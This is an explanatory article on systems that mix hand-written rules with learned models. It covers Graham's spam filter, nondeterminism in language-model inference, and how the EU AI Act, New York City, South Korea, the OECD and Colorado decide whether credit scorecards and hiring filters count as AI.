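# Systems that combine fixed rules with machine learning: legal definitions, audits and threat models

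## Rules, learned models and the ways they are combined

Many computer systems combine rules written by people with models fitted to data. Banks use them to score loan applicants, and employers use them to rank job candidates. Language models have made such systems more common, because a company that uses a language model usually surrounds it with ordinary software that controls what text the model receives and what happens to its output. Laws differ on which of these systems count as artificial intelligence, and engineers disagree on how much safety a fixed rule adds to a model that sometimes errs.

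A component is rule-based if people wrote its logic in advance, and learned if training fitted its behaviour to data. A hybrid pipeline is a chain of steps with at least one component of each kind.

### A spam filter built both ways

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described using both rules and a learned model to filter spam. He spent about six months writing rules. A very simple one, which looked for the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives (innocent messages wrongly flagged). But the last few percent of spam proved very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more innocent mail.

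So he tried statistics. He gathered about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and a program counted how often each word appeared in each pile. Leaving aside some limits on extreme values, a word that appeared *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* legitimate ones got the spam probability

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G).

For a new message, the program took the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5 and combined them by Bayes' rule. It divided the product of the *p* values by the sum of that product and the product of the (1 − *p*) values. Two words at 0.97 and 0.99 give 0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003), or about 0.9997. Graham reported that this filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail, but he tested it only on his own inbox, so the result is more a demonstration than a benchmark. Counting words also revealed clues that six months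 of rule-writing had not, such as the string "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

The learned filter also had hand-written parts. Graham chose the 2 in the formula by trial and error, to protect innocent mail. He gave words the program had never seen a probability of 0.4, and he treated a message as spam if its total was above 0.9. His filter was therefore a small hybrid pipeline. So is almost any trained model in practical use, because someone has to write the rule for what happens at each score. It is more useful to ask where a system's rules are and what they control than to ask whether the system is hybrid.

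Researchers also define hybrid systems in other ways. *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues, 2021) uses "hybrid" more broadly, so that a program that learns from logical statements counts even if nobody wrote any of its rules. The paper distinguishes where a model came from (training or human experts) from what it consists of (statistics, or explicit concepts and rules). People often confuse the two, but training can produce explicit rules.

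### "Deterministic" is a separate property

A component is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input, whether people wrote its logic or training produced it. People often use the word more loosely to mean "rule-based".

A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, can be both a set of rules and a model learned from data. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) present an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules for a given data set, and they note that every such list is a decision tree. They ran it on records of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. One list predicts reoffending for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with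 more than three priors, and predicts no reoffending for everyone else. Lists of this kind were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose workings are secret.

A clerk could apply that list by hand and would get the same answer for the same person every time. The algorithm chose the ages because they fitted the data, though the list reads like a policy that an official drafted. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models only predict and are unfit for making policy, because they are not causal and do not account for how serious each kind of mistake is. A reader could not tell this from the wording of the rules.

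The opposite case is just as easy to build. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company of that name, includes a script of about ten lines that shuffles eight numbers at random and adds them up. The numbers cancel out, so the true total is zero. Over 10,000 shuffles the script produced 102 different totals. A person wrote every line of it, and no training took place. (One line fixes the starting point of the random shuffling, so the published script does repeat itself exactly. Delete that line and the first total can change from run to run.)

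### Why language model outputs vary between identical runs

Because of rounding, adding the same eight numbers in a different order can change the total. Rounding is also why a language model can answer the same question differently even when all deliberate randomness is turned off.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score for every possible next token, and software then picks one. The pick usually involves some chance, and the "temperature" setting controls how much. At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, but the output still often varies when the same prompt is repeated. The AI company Anthropic has warned in its documentation that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". Some models don't let users change the temperature. *GPT-5 models*, a thread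 on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepted only the default temperature of 1.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

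Computers store most fractional numbers to a fixed count of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, and the remaining 3.4 is lost. The order of addition can therefore change the result. On a computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of these additions for each token.

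The order of the additions depends on other users' traffic. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, the same request may share its batch with different requests on each run, and the routines on the graphics chip adapt to the size of the batch. When many requests are waiting, one processor core can compute a whole sum. When few are waiting, the routine may split each sum across several cores, so that none sits idle, and then add the partial results. The numbers being added are the same, but the rounding happens in different places, so the scores differ slightly.

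Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attributed the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads inside the chip. Thinking Machines quoted that explanation and rejected it. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, using parallel threads, and got results identical to the last bit. It then rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. That seems to settle the cause of this kind of variation, though Yuan and colleagues also showed that changing the type or number of chips can alter the output.

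Whether the system is deterministic therefore depends on what counts as the input. The server returns the same answers whenever it receives exactly the same batch of requests. But a single user controls only one request in that batch and can't see the rest, so for the user the system is not deterministic.

Differences this small matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model put "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91% in one run; in another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token changes, the model generates everything after it from different text. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared 32,640 steps of a small model run alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 steps, all among the 4.3% where the two leading scores were closest. That is only 0.19% of steps, but a long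 answer has hundreds of them, and 53.8% of answers to a set of maths problems differed somewhere between the two conditions. These changes can also affect accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues ran one reasoning model on competition maths under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

Operators can remove the variation, but this takes more time or computing resources. In Thinking Machines' test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the repeatable version. Yuan and colleagues found that storing numbers with more digits nearly eliminated the problem, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty reported that this roughly doubles the memory and computation needed. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that testing at a single input length can wrongly suggest that a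 system is deterministic. With one small model, inputs of 512 tokens showed no variation at any batch size they tried, while inputs of 256 tokens showed altered scores at more than half of all steps.

### Four ways of joining the parts

Rule-based and learned components fit together in four main ways:

- A model's output feeds a rule. A spam filter computes a probability, and a written cut-off of 0.9 sends the message to the junk folder.
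- A gate checks a model's output. A language model proposes a change to a chip's circuit, and verification software must confirm that the circuit still works before engineers adopt it.
- A model calls fixed tools. An email assistant drafts a reply and then triggers a hand-written function that sends it.
- A model writes rules that later run without it. A language model writes a formula for scheduling jobs in a data centre, and the data centre runs the formula with no model involved.

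A gate checks an action that a model has proposed, and the action takes effect only if the gate accepts it. Graham's cut-off is not a gate, because his model produced only a number and the cut-off turned every number into an action. The more often a gate fails on the same cases as the model, the less risk it removes.

When a model uses tools, the written code stays fixed while the model's output determines which tool runs and with what inputs. Anthropic's documentation describes settings that let a developer require a particular tool, allow any of them or forbid them all. These settings limit what the model can do but don't ensure that its choices are correct. For example, a bug-free send function will still deliver the wrong message if the model supplies it.

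The chip and data-centre examples are real. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose programs, automated evaluators run and score them, and the best ones become the basis for the next round. One result was a short scheduling rule for Google's data centres which, by the company's account, had been in use for over a year and recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The company cites engineers' ability to read and debug the rule as an advantage. An update, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes another rule, for reorganising stored data in one of Google's databases, which cut excess writing to storage by 20%. Van Bekkum and colleagues allowed for two origins, training and human experts. A program written by a language model and selected by automated scoring looks like one of Graham's rules but was produced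 more like the Florida list, so it doesn't fit easily under either origin.

Real systems often use several of these arrangements at once. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed "agents", systems in which a language model carries out tasks in several steps. In 16 of the 20, people had laid out the sequence of steps in advance. One, which helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks; the model does the work within each step but can't change the order. Some teams whose agents could alter systems put rule-based checks between the agent's changes and the live system. Others had a second language model score each response and sent low-scoring responses to human experts, so the checker may also be a learned model. The interviews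 suggest that the hybrid pipeline is an ordinary way to build with language models, but the sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts and dates from 2025, so 16 in 20 is not a reliable estimate for the whole industry.

### Duties, audits and attacks

Mixed systems raise three practical questions: who owes which duty, what an auditor should examine, and what an attacker or a fault can reach. Suppose the insurance agent wrongly classifies a treatment as unnecessary, and a patient goes without it. The company that trained the model, the firm that wrote the sequence of steps and the clinic that relied on the answer all contributed to the outcome. Which of them owed the patient a duty may depend on whether the law treats all, part or none of the pipeline as AI.

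An auditor of the same system could read the written steps, test the model by itself, or run the entire pipeline on realistic cases. These methods can produce different results. Even if the steps are correct, they may pass the model's bad judgement on to the insurer, and a model that passes its tests in isolation may receive the wrong patient's coverage record from the previous step.

Graham asked in 2002 how well spammers could get past his filter if they knew exactly how it worked. Misspelling a word defeats a rule that looks for that word, but to beat the learned filter, a spammer would have to write something that resembled the recipient's ordinary mail. One spam got through to Graham because it happened to be full of programming terms that were also common in his legitimate messages. His filter could only sort mail, so the worst result was a junk message in the inbox or a good one in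 the junk folder. If a model that can send email processes the same messages, a stranger's message may affect anything the model's tools can access.

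## A credit scorecard under the European Union's definition of AI

A credit scorecard is a table that awards points for facts about a loan applicant, such as income or past late payments. The lender adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off, which a clerk could do on paper. Under the European Union's AI Act, a lender that uses a scorecard may have extensive duties or none, depending partly on how the point values were set.

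*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) explores this with two scorecards built from the same 150,000 borrower records. Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven, a colleague at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, let software make most of the choices for one card and made them by hand for the other. The records come from a public data-science competition, and each gives ten facts about a borrower and shows whether that person defaulted, meaning they fell more than 90 days behind on a payment. The researchers left out age and number of dependents on ethical grounds, built both cards on 70% of the records and tested them on the other 30%.

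### Building the two scorecards

The builder of a scorecard first divides each fact into bands, called bins, such as monthly incomes from 3,000 to 5,000. Each bin then gets a "weight of evidence":

WoE = ln(share of all non-defaulters who are in the bin) − ln(share of all defaulters who are in the bin).

For example, when Poretschkin and Naeven divided the known incomes into six bands of roughly equal size, the lowest band held 13.1% of the non-defaulters and 17.6% of the defaulters. Its weight is therefore ln(0.131 / 0.176), or about −0.30. A negative weight means defaulters are over-represented in that band.

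Next comes logistic regression, a standard statistical method that works out how much each fact should count. It estimates the probability of default as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where *x* is the applicant's list of weights of evidence. The fitting procedure chooses the multipliers *w* and the constant *b* that best match the records. Finally, the builder rescales the result so that every 20 extra points double the odds that the applicant will not default. On the automated card, a borrower with no payments 30 to 59 days late in the past two years gets 8 points, and a borrower with two or more gets −28. That difference of 36 points divides the odds by about 3.5.

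For the automated card, a decision-tree program chose the bins. It looked for the cut that most reduced entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is, and then cut the resulting groups in the same way. Entropy is H = −Σ p log p, where *p* is the share of each outcome in the group, so a bin of only defaulters has zero entropy. The researchers required every bin to hold at least 5% of the borrowers and the risk to move in one direction from one bin to the next, so that a higher income never lowered the score. Another program picked the facts, adding whichever one improved the card most until the best remaining one improved it too little.

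For the manual card, Poretschkin and Naeven studied tables of default rates, chose the cuts themselves and revised them several times. They dropped any fact whose bins they couldn't explain intuitively. The regression still computed the multipliers from the data.

The two cards look much alike. The manual card has five income bands with round limits (3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000), while the automated card has eight, with limits such as 3,332.5 and 3,920.5. For the three facts that count late payments, the bins are identical and the points differ by at most one.

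The cards also performed almost equally. On one measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the automated card scored 0.8517 and the manual card 0.8502. AUROC is the chance that a card ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Since only about 7% of the borrowers defaulted, a card can have a high AUROC and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Average precision is a better guide to that. If applicants are ranked from riskiest to safest, precision is the share of those above a given point who defaulted, and recall is the share of all defaulters who are above it. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a random ranking would score about 0.07. Here the automated card led by 0.3737 to 0.3602, a slightly clearer advantage,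 but one split of one data set is weak evidence that it would hold elsewhere.

### Five levels of inference

EU law distinguishes AI from other software mainly by its capability to infer how to generate outputs. Poretschkin and Naeven turned this into a scale that measures how far data, rather than people, determined the way a system gets from input to output.

| Level | What the data determine | Examples |
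|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: people fix every step | Hand-written rules, simple counts |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula that people chose | Logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several ready-made structures to use | Automatic selection of variables |
| 3a | The structure itself, in readable form | Decision trees, learned rules |
| 3b | The structure itself, in a form that nobody can write out as rules | Comparison with the most similar past cases |
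| 4 | The features that the system works with, as well as the structure | Deep neural networks, language models |

The manual scorecard combines Level 0 binning with a Level 1 regression. The automated scorecard combines tree-based binning (Level 3a), automatic selection of facts (Level 2) and a regression (Level 1). Poretschkin and Naeven place the first scorecard at Level 1 and the second at Level 3a, under the rule that a system takes the level of its highest-level component. They admit introducing this rule tacitly, and they offer little argument for it.

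The rule has some merit, because someone who looked only at the final regression would put both cards at Level 1 and miss that software set the bins on one of them. But under the rule, a very small part can determine the level of the whole card. If a lender set the bins by hand for seven facts and used a decision tree for the eighth, the card would be at Level 3a.

Two neighbouring income bands on the automated card carry the same number of points, so an expert would probably merge them. The researchers think the card would stay at Level 3a after this change, because the tree's basic structure would survive. The card would lose this higher level if the expert replaced the tree's cuts with new ones. The researchers don't say how much editing it would take for the card to lose the level.

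The border between Levels 2 and 3 is also a matter of degree. If cuts can fall only on the whole numbers from 1 to 99, there are 99 ways to place one cut and more than 71 million ways to place five. Poretschkin and Naeven regard a very small number of cuts as a choice from a menu and a larger number as construction. By that reasoning, using a tree to group a handful of possible late-payment counts into bins involves hardly any construction.

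The late-payment rows look almost the same on both cards but have different levels because of their history, so an inspector who has only the finished table can't classify it. The Florida rule list posed the same problem because it read like a written policy, although an algorithm had chosen it.

### Testing the cards against the Act

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system by seven elements. The system runs on machines, has some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and pursues explicit or implicit objectives. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions or decisions, that can affect the physical or digital world.

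Most of these elements do little to separate AI from ordinary software, so the distinction depends mainly on inference. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treats a program as autonomous enough if it produces the output by itself, even when a person types in the data. The definition also states that a system "may" adapt after deployment, not that it must, so a fixed table can qualify.

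Under Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, inference includes the capability to derive "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" (human beings). This leaves open whether it covers systems whose rules were written by a language model. The European Commission takes the capability to derive models or algorithms to concern mainly the phase in which developers build the system. How a scorecard was built is therefore legally relevant, even if the finished table doesn't show it.

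The automated card easily passes the test because software derived its bins, its choice of facts and its multipliers from data. The manual card is harder to classify. People set the bins, but the regression derived the multipliers from the records. On a plain reading of Recital 12, this card is also AI because its rules were not defined "solely" by people.

The Commission's guidelines make that less certain. They exclude systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission reasons that such models can infer but don't go beyond "basic data processing". Poretschkin and Naeven point out that this contradicts Recital 12, under which the capacity to infer is what takes a system beyond basic data processing. They also note that a regression model is the result of an optimisation, and that nobody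 builds a scorecard to speed up an optimisation method.

They see two ways to read the passage. Level 1 is outside the Act if the passage excludes regression models, but inside it if fitting a formula's numbers to data counts as deriving a model. They conclude that Level 0 is certainly not AI, that Levels 3 and 4 have the capability to infer, and that Levels 1 and 2 are unclear. If Level 1 is outside, a lender could avoid the Act by setting its bins by hand, which lowered AUROC by 0.0015 in this experiment.

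### Where the guidelines strain

Even at Level 0, only some systems fall outside the definition. Recital 12 also counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI, and these may learn nothing from data. Poretschkin and Naeven leave them out of their scale. The European Commission's example is early expert systems for medical diagnosis, in which programmers encoded what doctors knew and the program drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. But the Commission excludes "classical heuristics", such as a chess program that searches possible moves and rates the positions with a human-written formula.

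It is hard to see what separates expert systems from basic software. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques, and the chess program uses a search. A later passage mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining why they are not AI. One possible distinction is that an expert system has a general engine that combines rules in ways nobody laid out beforehand, while basic software follows fixed steps. The references to deductive engines and "chaining" suggest this distinction, but the Commission never states it as a test. A lender with several hundred hand-written lending rules would struggle to tell whether they count as AI.

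EU legislators have since confirmed that AI doesn't have to involve training. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the Act, adds a list of AI types for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. One type covers expert systems and "AI systems based on search and optimisation". Under the amended Article 10(6), high-risk systems built without training have to meet the Act's data-quality requirements only for their test data.

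Some hybrid weather models use machine learning to approximate clouds or turbulence and feed the results into equations from physics. The Commission doesn't consider these models AI, because the learned part only makes an established calculation faster. On the Fraunhofer scale, however, a neural network doing this job would be at Level 4, and the highest-level rule would bring the whole forecasting system under the definition. The two approaches conflict, and the Commission's seems more sensible because it considers what the learned component is for, not only whether one exists. But a bad estimate of the clouds still produces a bad forecast, even if the estimate was meant to save time.

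The Commission also excludes simple predictors, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average. Its general principle is that a system is out of scope, "due to its performance", if a basic statistical learning rule can match that performance. This is a problem because whether a program counts as AI would then depend on how well some simpler program does the same job. The manual scorecard nearly matched the automated one, so if the manual card's regression counted as a basic rule, the automated card might be out of scope too, including its tree. The Commission probably did not intend this, since all its examples are averages and similarly trivial predictors, but the wording allows it.

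The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically.

### Should regression count?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, objected as soon as the first version of the guidelines came out in February 2025. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that logistic regression is outside the Act only when it is used to improve an optimisation. It relies on another paragraph, where the Commission distinguishes making a system run more efficiently from adjusting its decision-making model. In ICCL's view, a regression that helps to decide who gets a benefit adjusts the decision-making model, so it is in scope. ICCL also noticed the contradiction with Recital 12, and called the Commission's reasoning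 "bizarre" for treating many years of established use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing. The Commission kept the disputed passages in the July 2025 text.

The first argument for a narrow scope comes from the Act's drafting history, which Poretschkin and Naeven recount. The first draft came with a list of AI methods that included general statistical and optimisation procedures. Critics objected that this would cover much conventional software. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, then proposed replacing the list with recitals, one of which named logistic regression as a machine learning technique. The final Act contains neither the list nor the reference to logistic regression. During the Commission's consultation on the definition, industry representatives repeatedly doubted that logistic regression should count as AI. Banks can also argue that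 existing legislation already strictly regulates their use of such models, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes.

For credit scoring, ICCL's reading seems the stronger one. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and lenders often use regression for it. If regression were not AI, that entry would miss many of the systems it appears to describe. The worry about regulating ordinary software is also weaker than it first seems because, according to the Commission, the vast majority of systems that meet the definition face no requirements under the Act. But these arguments don't settle whether regression in general is AI, and a court could still side with the industry.

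### When a scorecard is high-risk

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. They include risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and controls on data quality. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system must be AI to be high-risk. It then qualifies if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, is itself such a product, or has a use listed in Annex III of the Act.

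The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article from a compliance-software company, the consultation was extended to 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The draft's details may therefore change.

Point 5(b) of Annex III, as DLA Piper quotes it, covers AI systems intended "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission would apply the point even when a credit agency produces the score and a different company decides on the loan. In its SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice took a similar view of credit agencies under data protection law. The point does not cover systems that only score companies, only value collateral or only handle loans for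 leisure and travel. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification.

A provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, can sometimes claim an exemption under Article 6(3). The system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents or finding duplicates;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
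- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

The exemption in Article 6(3) does not cover systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. The European Commission lists economic situation and reliability among those characteristics. A credit scorecard evaluates both, so neither Fraunhofer card could qualify for the exemption. If the cards are AI and a lender uses them for ordinary consumer loans, they are high-risk.

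### Several systems, one decision

A lender could not avoid this result just by splitting a scorecard into modules that each do something harmless. The draft treats AI systems that form part of a more complex one as a single system if their joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". A module that would be exempt by itself then loses its exemption. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose. Only procedural or preparatory functions that are "genuinely separable", and whose outputs don't materially influence the individual case, can stay outside the combined system.

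This is a sensible defence against evasion, but it can classify the same tool in different ways. The Commission would exempt an AI system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, provided the official reviews the relevant information. If a similar tool summarised bank statements and passed the results straight to a scoring model, its output would shape the score, and on a literal reading the tool would not be exempt.

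The draft's passage on bank capital does not fit this rule well. Banks use internal models to estimate how much capital they must hold against possible losses. If a separate credit-scoring system uses the output of such a model, the Commission would treat only the scoring system as high-risk, even though the capital model contributes to the credit decision. The draft leaves the boundary between systems to case-by-case assessment.

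The rule on combinations refers to "several AI systems", but much of a lending pipeline may not be AI. For example, a lender might automatically refuse anyone with a monthly income below 1,500, score everyone else with a learned scorecard, and approve those who score above 620. People wrote the income rule and the approval cutoff, so those two steps may not count as AI.

The approval cut-off is almost certainly part of the AI system. It turns the score into a decision, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines count ordinary code and instructions among the software components of an AI system. The amended Act also supports this reading. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies the "tools, services, components, or processes" used in it, and nothing in that phrase limits it to AI.

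It is less clear whether the income rule is part of the system, because it runs before the model. A lender could describe it as separate software, and then an applicant with an income of 1,400 would fall outside the Act, while one with an income of 1,600 and a low score would fall within it. Treating the rule as part of the system fits the draft's purpose better, since the rule and the model serve the same decision and the rule plainly influences the outcome. The draft doesn't say this, which is worth fixing in the final version.

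If the lender drops the model and refuses people with simple fixed rules alone, there is no AI system to classify, however many loans the rules deny. No reading of the rule on combinations changes this. The draft makes it hard to escape the Act by dividing an AI system into smaller ones, but it does much less to stop a lender from moving the decisive step into ordinary software.

### When the duties begin

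The definition has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Act's general application date stayed at 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates.

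| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of AI and the first bans |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

If a private lender's scorecard is already in use before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The two sets of guidelines give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, but the amended Article 111(2) has replaced that date. For scorecards that are part of a bank's approved capital models, the European Commission's draft refers to existing banking law's definition of a material change.

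For other lenders, what counts as significant is debatable. Replacing hand-set bins with a decision tree looks like a change of design. Rerunning the same regression on newer records changes every multiplier but not the structure, so a lender could reasonably claim that the design is unchanged.

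## One hiring filter under other legal definitions

Under EU law, whether a credit scorecard counts as AI depends mainly on how its developers built it. Laws elsewhere use different tests, so one law can cover software that another doesn't. Hiring software is useful for comparing these laws because several jurisdictions regulate it directly.

Suppose a company that runs private clinics advertises nursing jobs and 1,000 people apply. Software rejects 250 who list no nursing licence and another 150 who have been out of work for more than two years. A model trained on past hires scores the remaining 600 from 0 to 100. A recruiter sees only the 60 who pass a fixed cut-off of 70, interviews some of them and makes the final choice.

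In a second version, the company replaces the model and its cut-off with a requirement of eight years of experience, which also leaves 60 people. In both versions, the company rejects 940 people without anyone reading their applications. These numbers are hypothetical.

### New York City's two tests

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, quotes the law's two-part definition. The tool must derive from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" (a test of technique) and must "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" (a test of the tool's role).

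The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines both parts. The part on technique requires that the tool produce a prediction or classification, and that a computer "at least in part" identify the inputs, their relative importance and, if applicable, other parameters, in order to improve accuracy. The clinics' model meets this test if training determined which facts in an application matter and how much. The licence and gap rules don't meet it, because people chose the facts and the limits, so the law no longer applies once the company removes the model.

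Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* quotes a further condition from an earlier proposal, which covered a model only if its developers had refined it by cross-validation (repeatedly fitting it to part of the data and checking it on the rest) or with separate training and testing data. A carelessly built model could have fallen outside the law because nobody had tested it. The department dropped the condition from the final rules and said it changed the definition to expand its scope.

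The definition can still be read two ways when people chose a model's inputs. An employer whose model resembled the manual credit scorecard could argue that a computer must help identify both the inputs and their importance, since the rule joins them with "and". But the words "at least in part" suggest that helping with one is enough. The EU guidelines are also unclear about much the same kind of model.

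A tool meets the role test if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The clinics rely solely on the score when they choose 60 people out of 600. All 600 have already passed the licence and gap rules, which weakens any argument that those rules matter more because failing either one excludes an applicant. The tool still meets the test even though a recruiter makes the final choice. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gives the example of a tool that only screens applicants at an early stage, and says that it needs an audit.

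The wording on weight is easier to get around. Suppose a recruiter also rates each of the 600 applications, and the company ranks people by the average of the rating and the model's score. The score then has no more weight than the rating, so the tool may be outside the law. But equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, and the two are uncorrelated, the variance of the average is (20² + 2²)/4 = 101. The model's scores account for 100 of that, or 99%. The rules don't specify whether "weighted" refers to the formula or to the effect.

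### South Korea and the OECD definition

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines artificial intelligence as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and language understanding. The Act classes evaluations that significantly affect people's rights, including those in hiring, as "high-impact" uses, which carry duties such as risk management and human oversight.

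The first version fits because the clinics' model learns from past hires and evaluates people. The second version, which has only the rules, is harder to place but probably doesn't fit. It rejects someone for a two-year gap by comparing two numbers. A recruiter who rejected the same person would be exercising judgement, but if reaching the same result were enough, nearly any program that compares numbers would be AI. The Act also defines an "AI system" as one that infers outputs with some degree of autonomy and adaptiveness, which the rules alone are unlikely to do.

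That second definition closely resembles the definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD adopted its definition in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. The revised version is almost identical to the EU AI Act's, including the test of inference. Colorado's 2024 AI law used much the same words, and California's civil rights regulations use a shorter version.

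*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traced this influence through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and 37 academic papers selected from 896. The researchers found that most regulatory and standards definitions derive from the OECD's work. In their view, the OECD's later changes "compounded rather than resolved conceptual ambiguities", especially about where a model ends and the surrounding system begins.

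The OECD's concept was never limited to machine learning. Sun and colleagues quote its 2019 explanation that a model can rest on "data and/or expert knowledge" and that people or automated tools can build it. Under that explanation, the licence and gap rules could be a small model of a suitable nurse, based on what managers know about the job. The explanation has no exclusion like the EU's for rules written solely by people, so two laws can share almost the same definition and still treat the second version of the filter differently.

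### Colorado drops the word "AI"

Colorado has since abandoned the OECD's approach. It replaced its 2024 law on "high risk artificial intelligence systems" with one that covers "automated decision-making technology". CFO Dive, a business news site, reports that the new law also drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination. The governor signed it in May 2026, and according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

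The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines the technology as anything that processes personal data and "uses computation to generate output" that helps to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The definition doesn't mention learning or inference. A licence check meets it because the check processes personal data and classifies the applicant.

For the law to apply, the output must "materially influence" an important decision, such as one about access to a job. It must be more than a de minimis (negligible) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or constraining the options. Both versions of the clinics' filter meet this test for 940 people. The company would have to tell applicants that it uses such technology and explain within 30 days the technology's role to those it rejects. Rejected applicants could also ask to correct their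 data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision.

One of the main questions for the state's rule-makers was how much influence counts as more than negligible. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) included two possible standards in August. Under Standard 1, only a trifling or incidental factor would be negligible. Under Standard 2, a factor could be negligible if other, independent evidence played a significantly larger role. Standard 2 covers fewer tools, since a score could noticeably affect a decision and still fall outside the law. An October draft adopted Standard 2.

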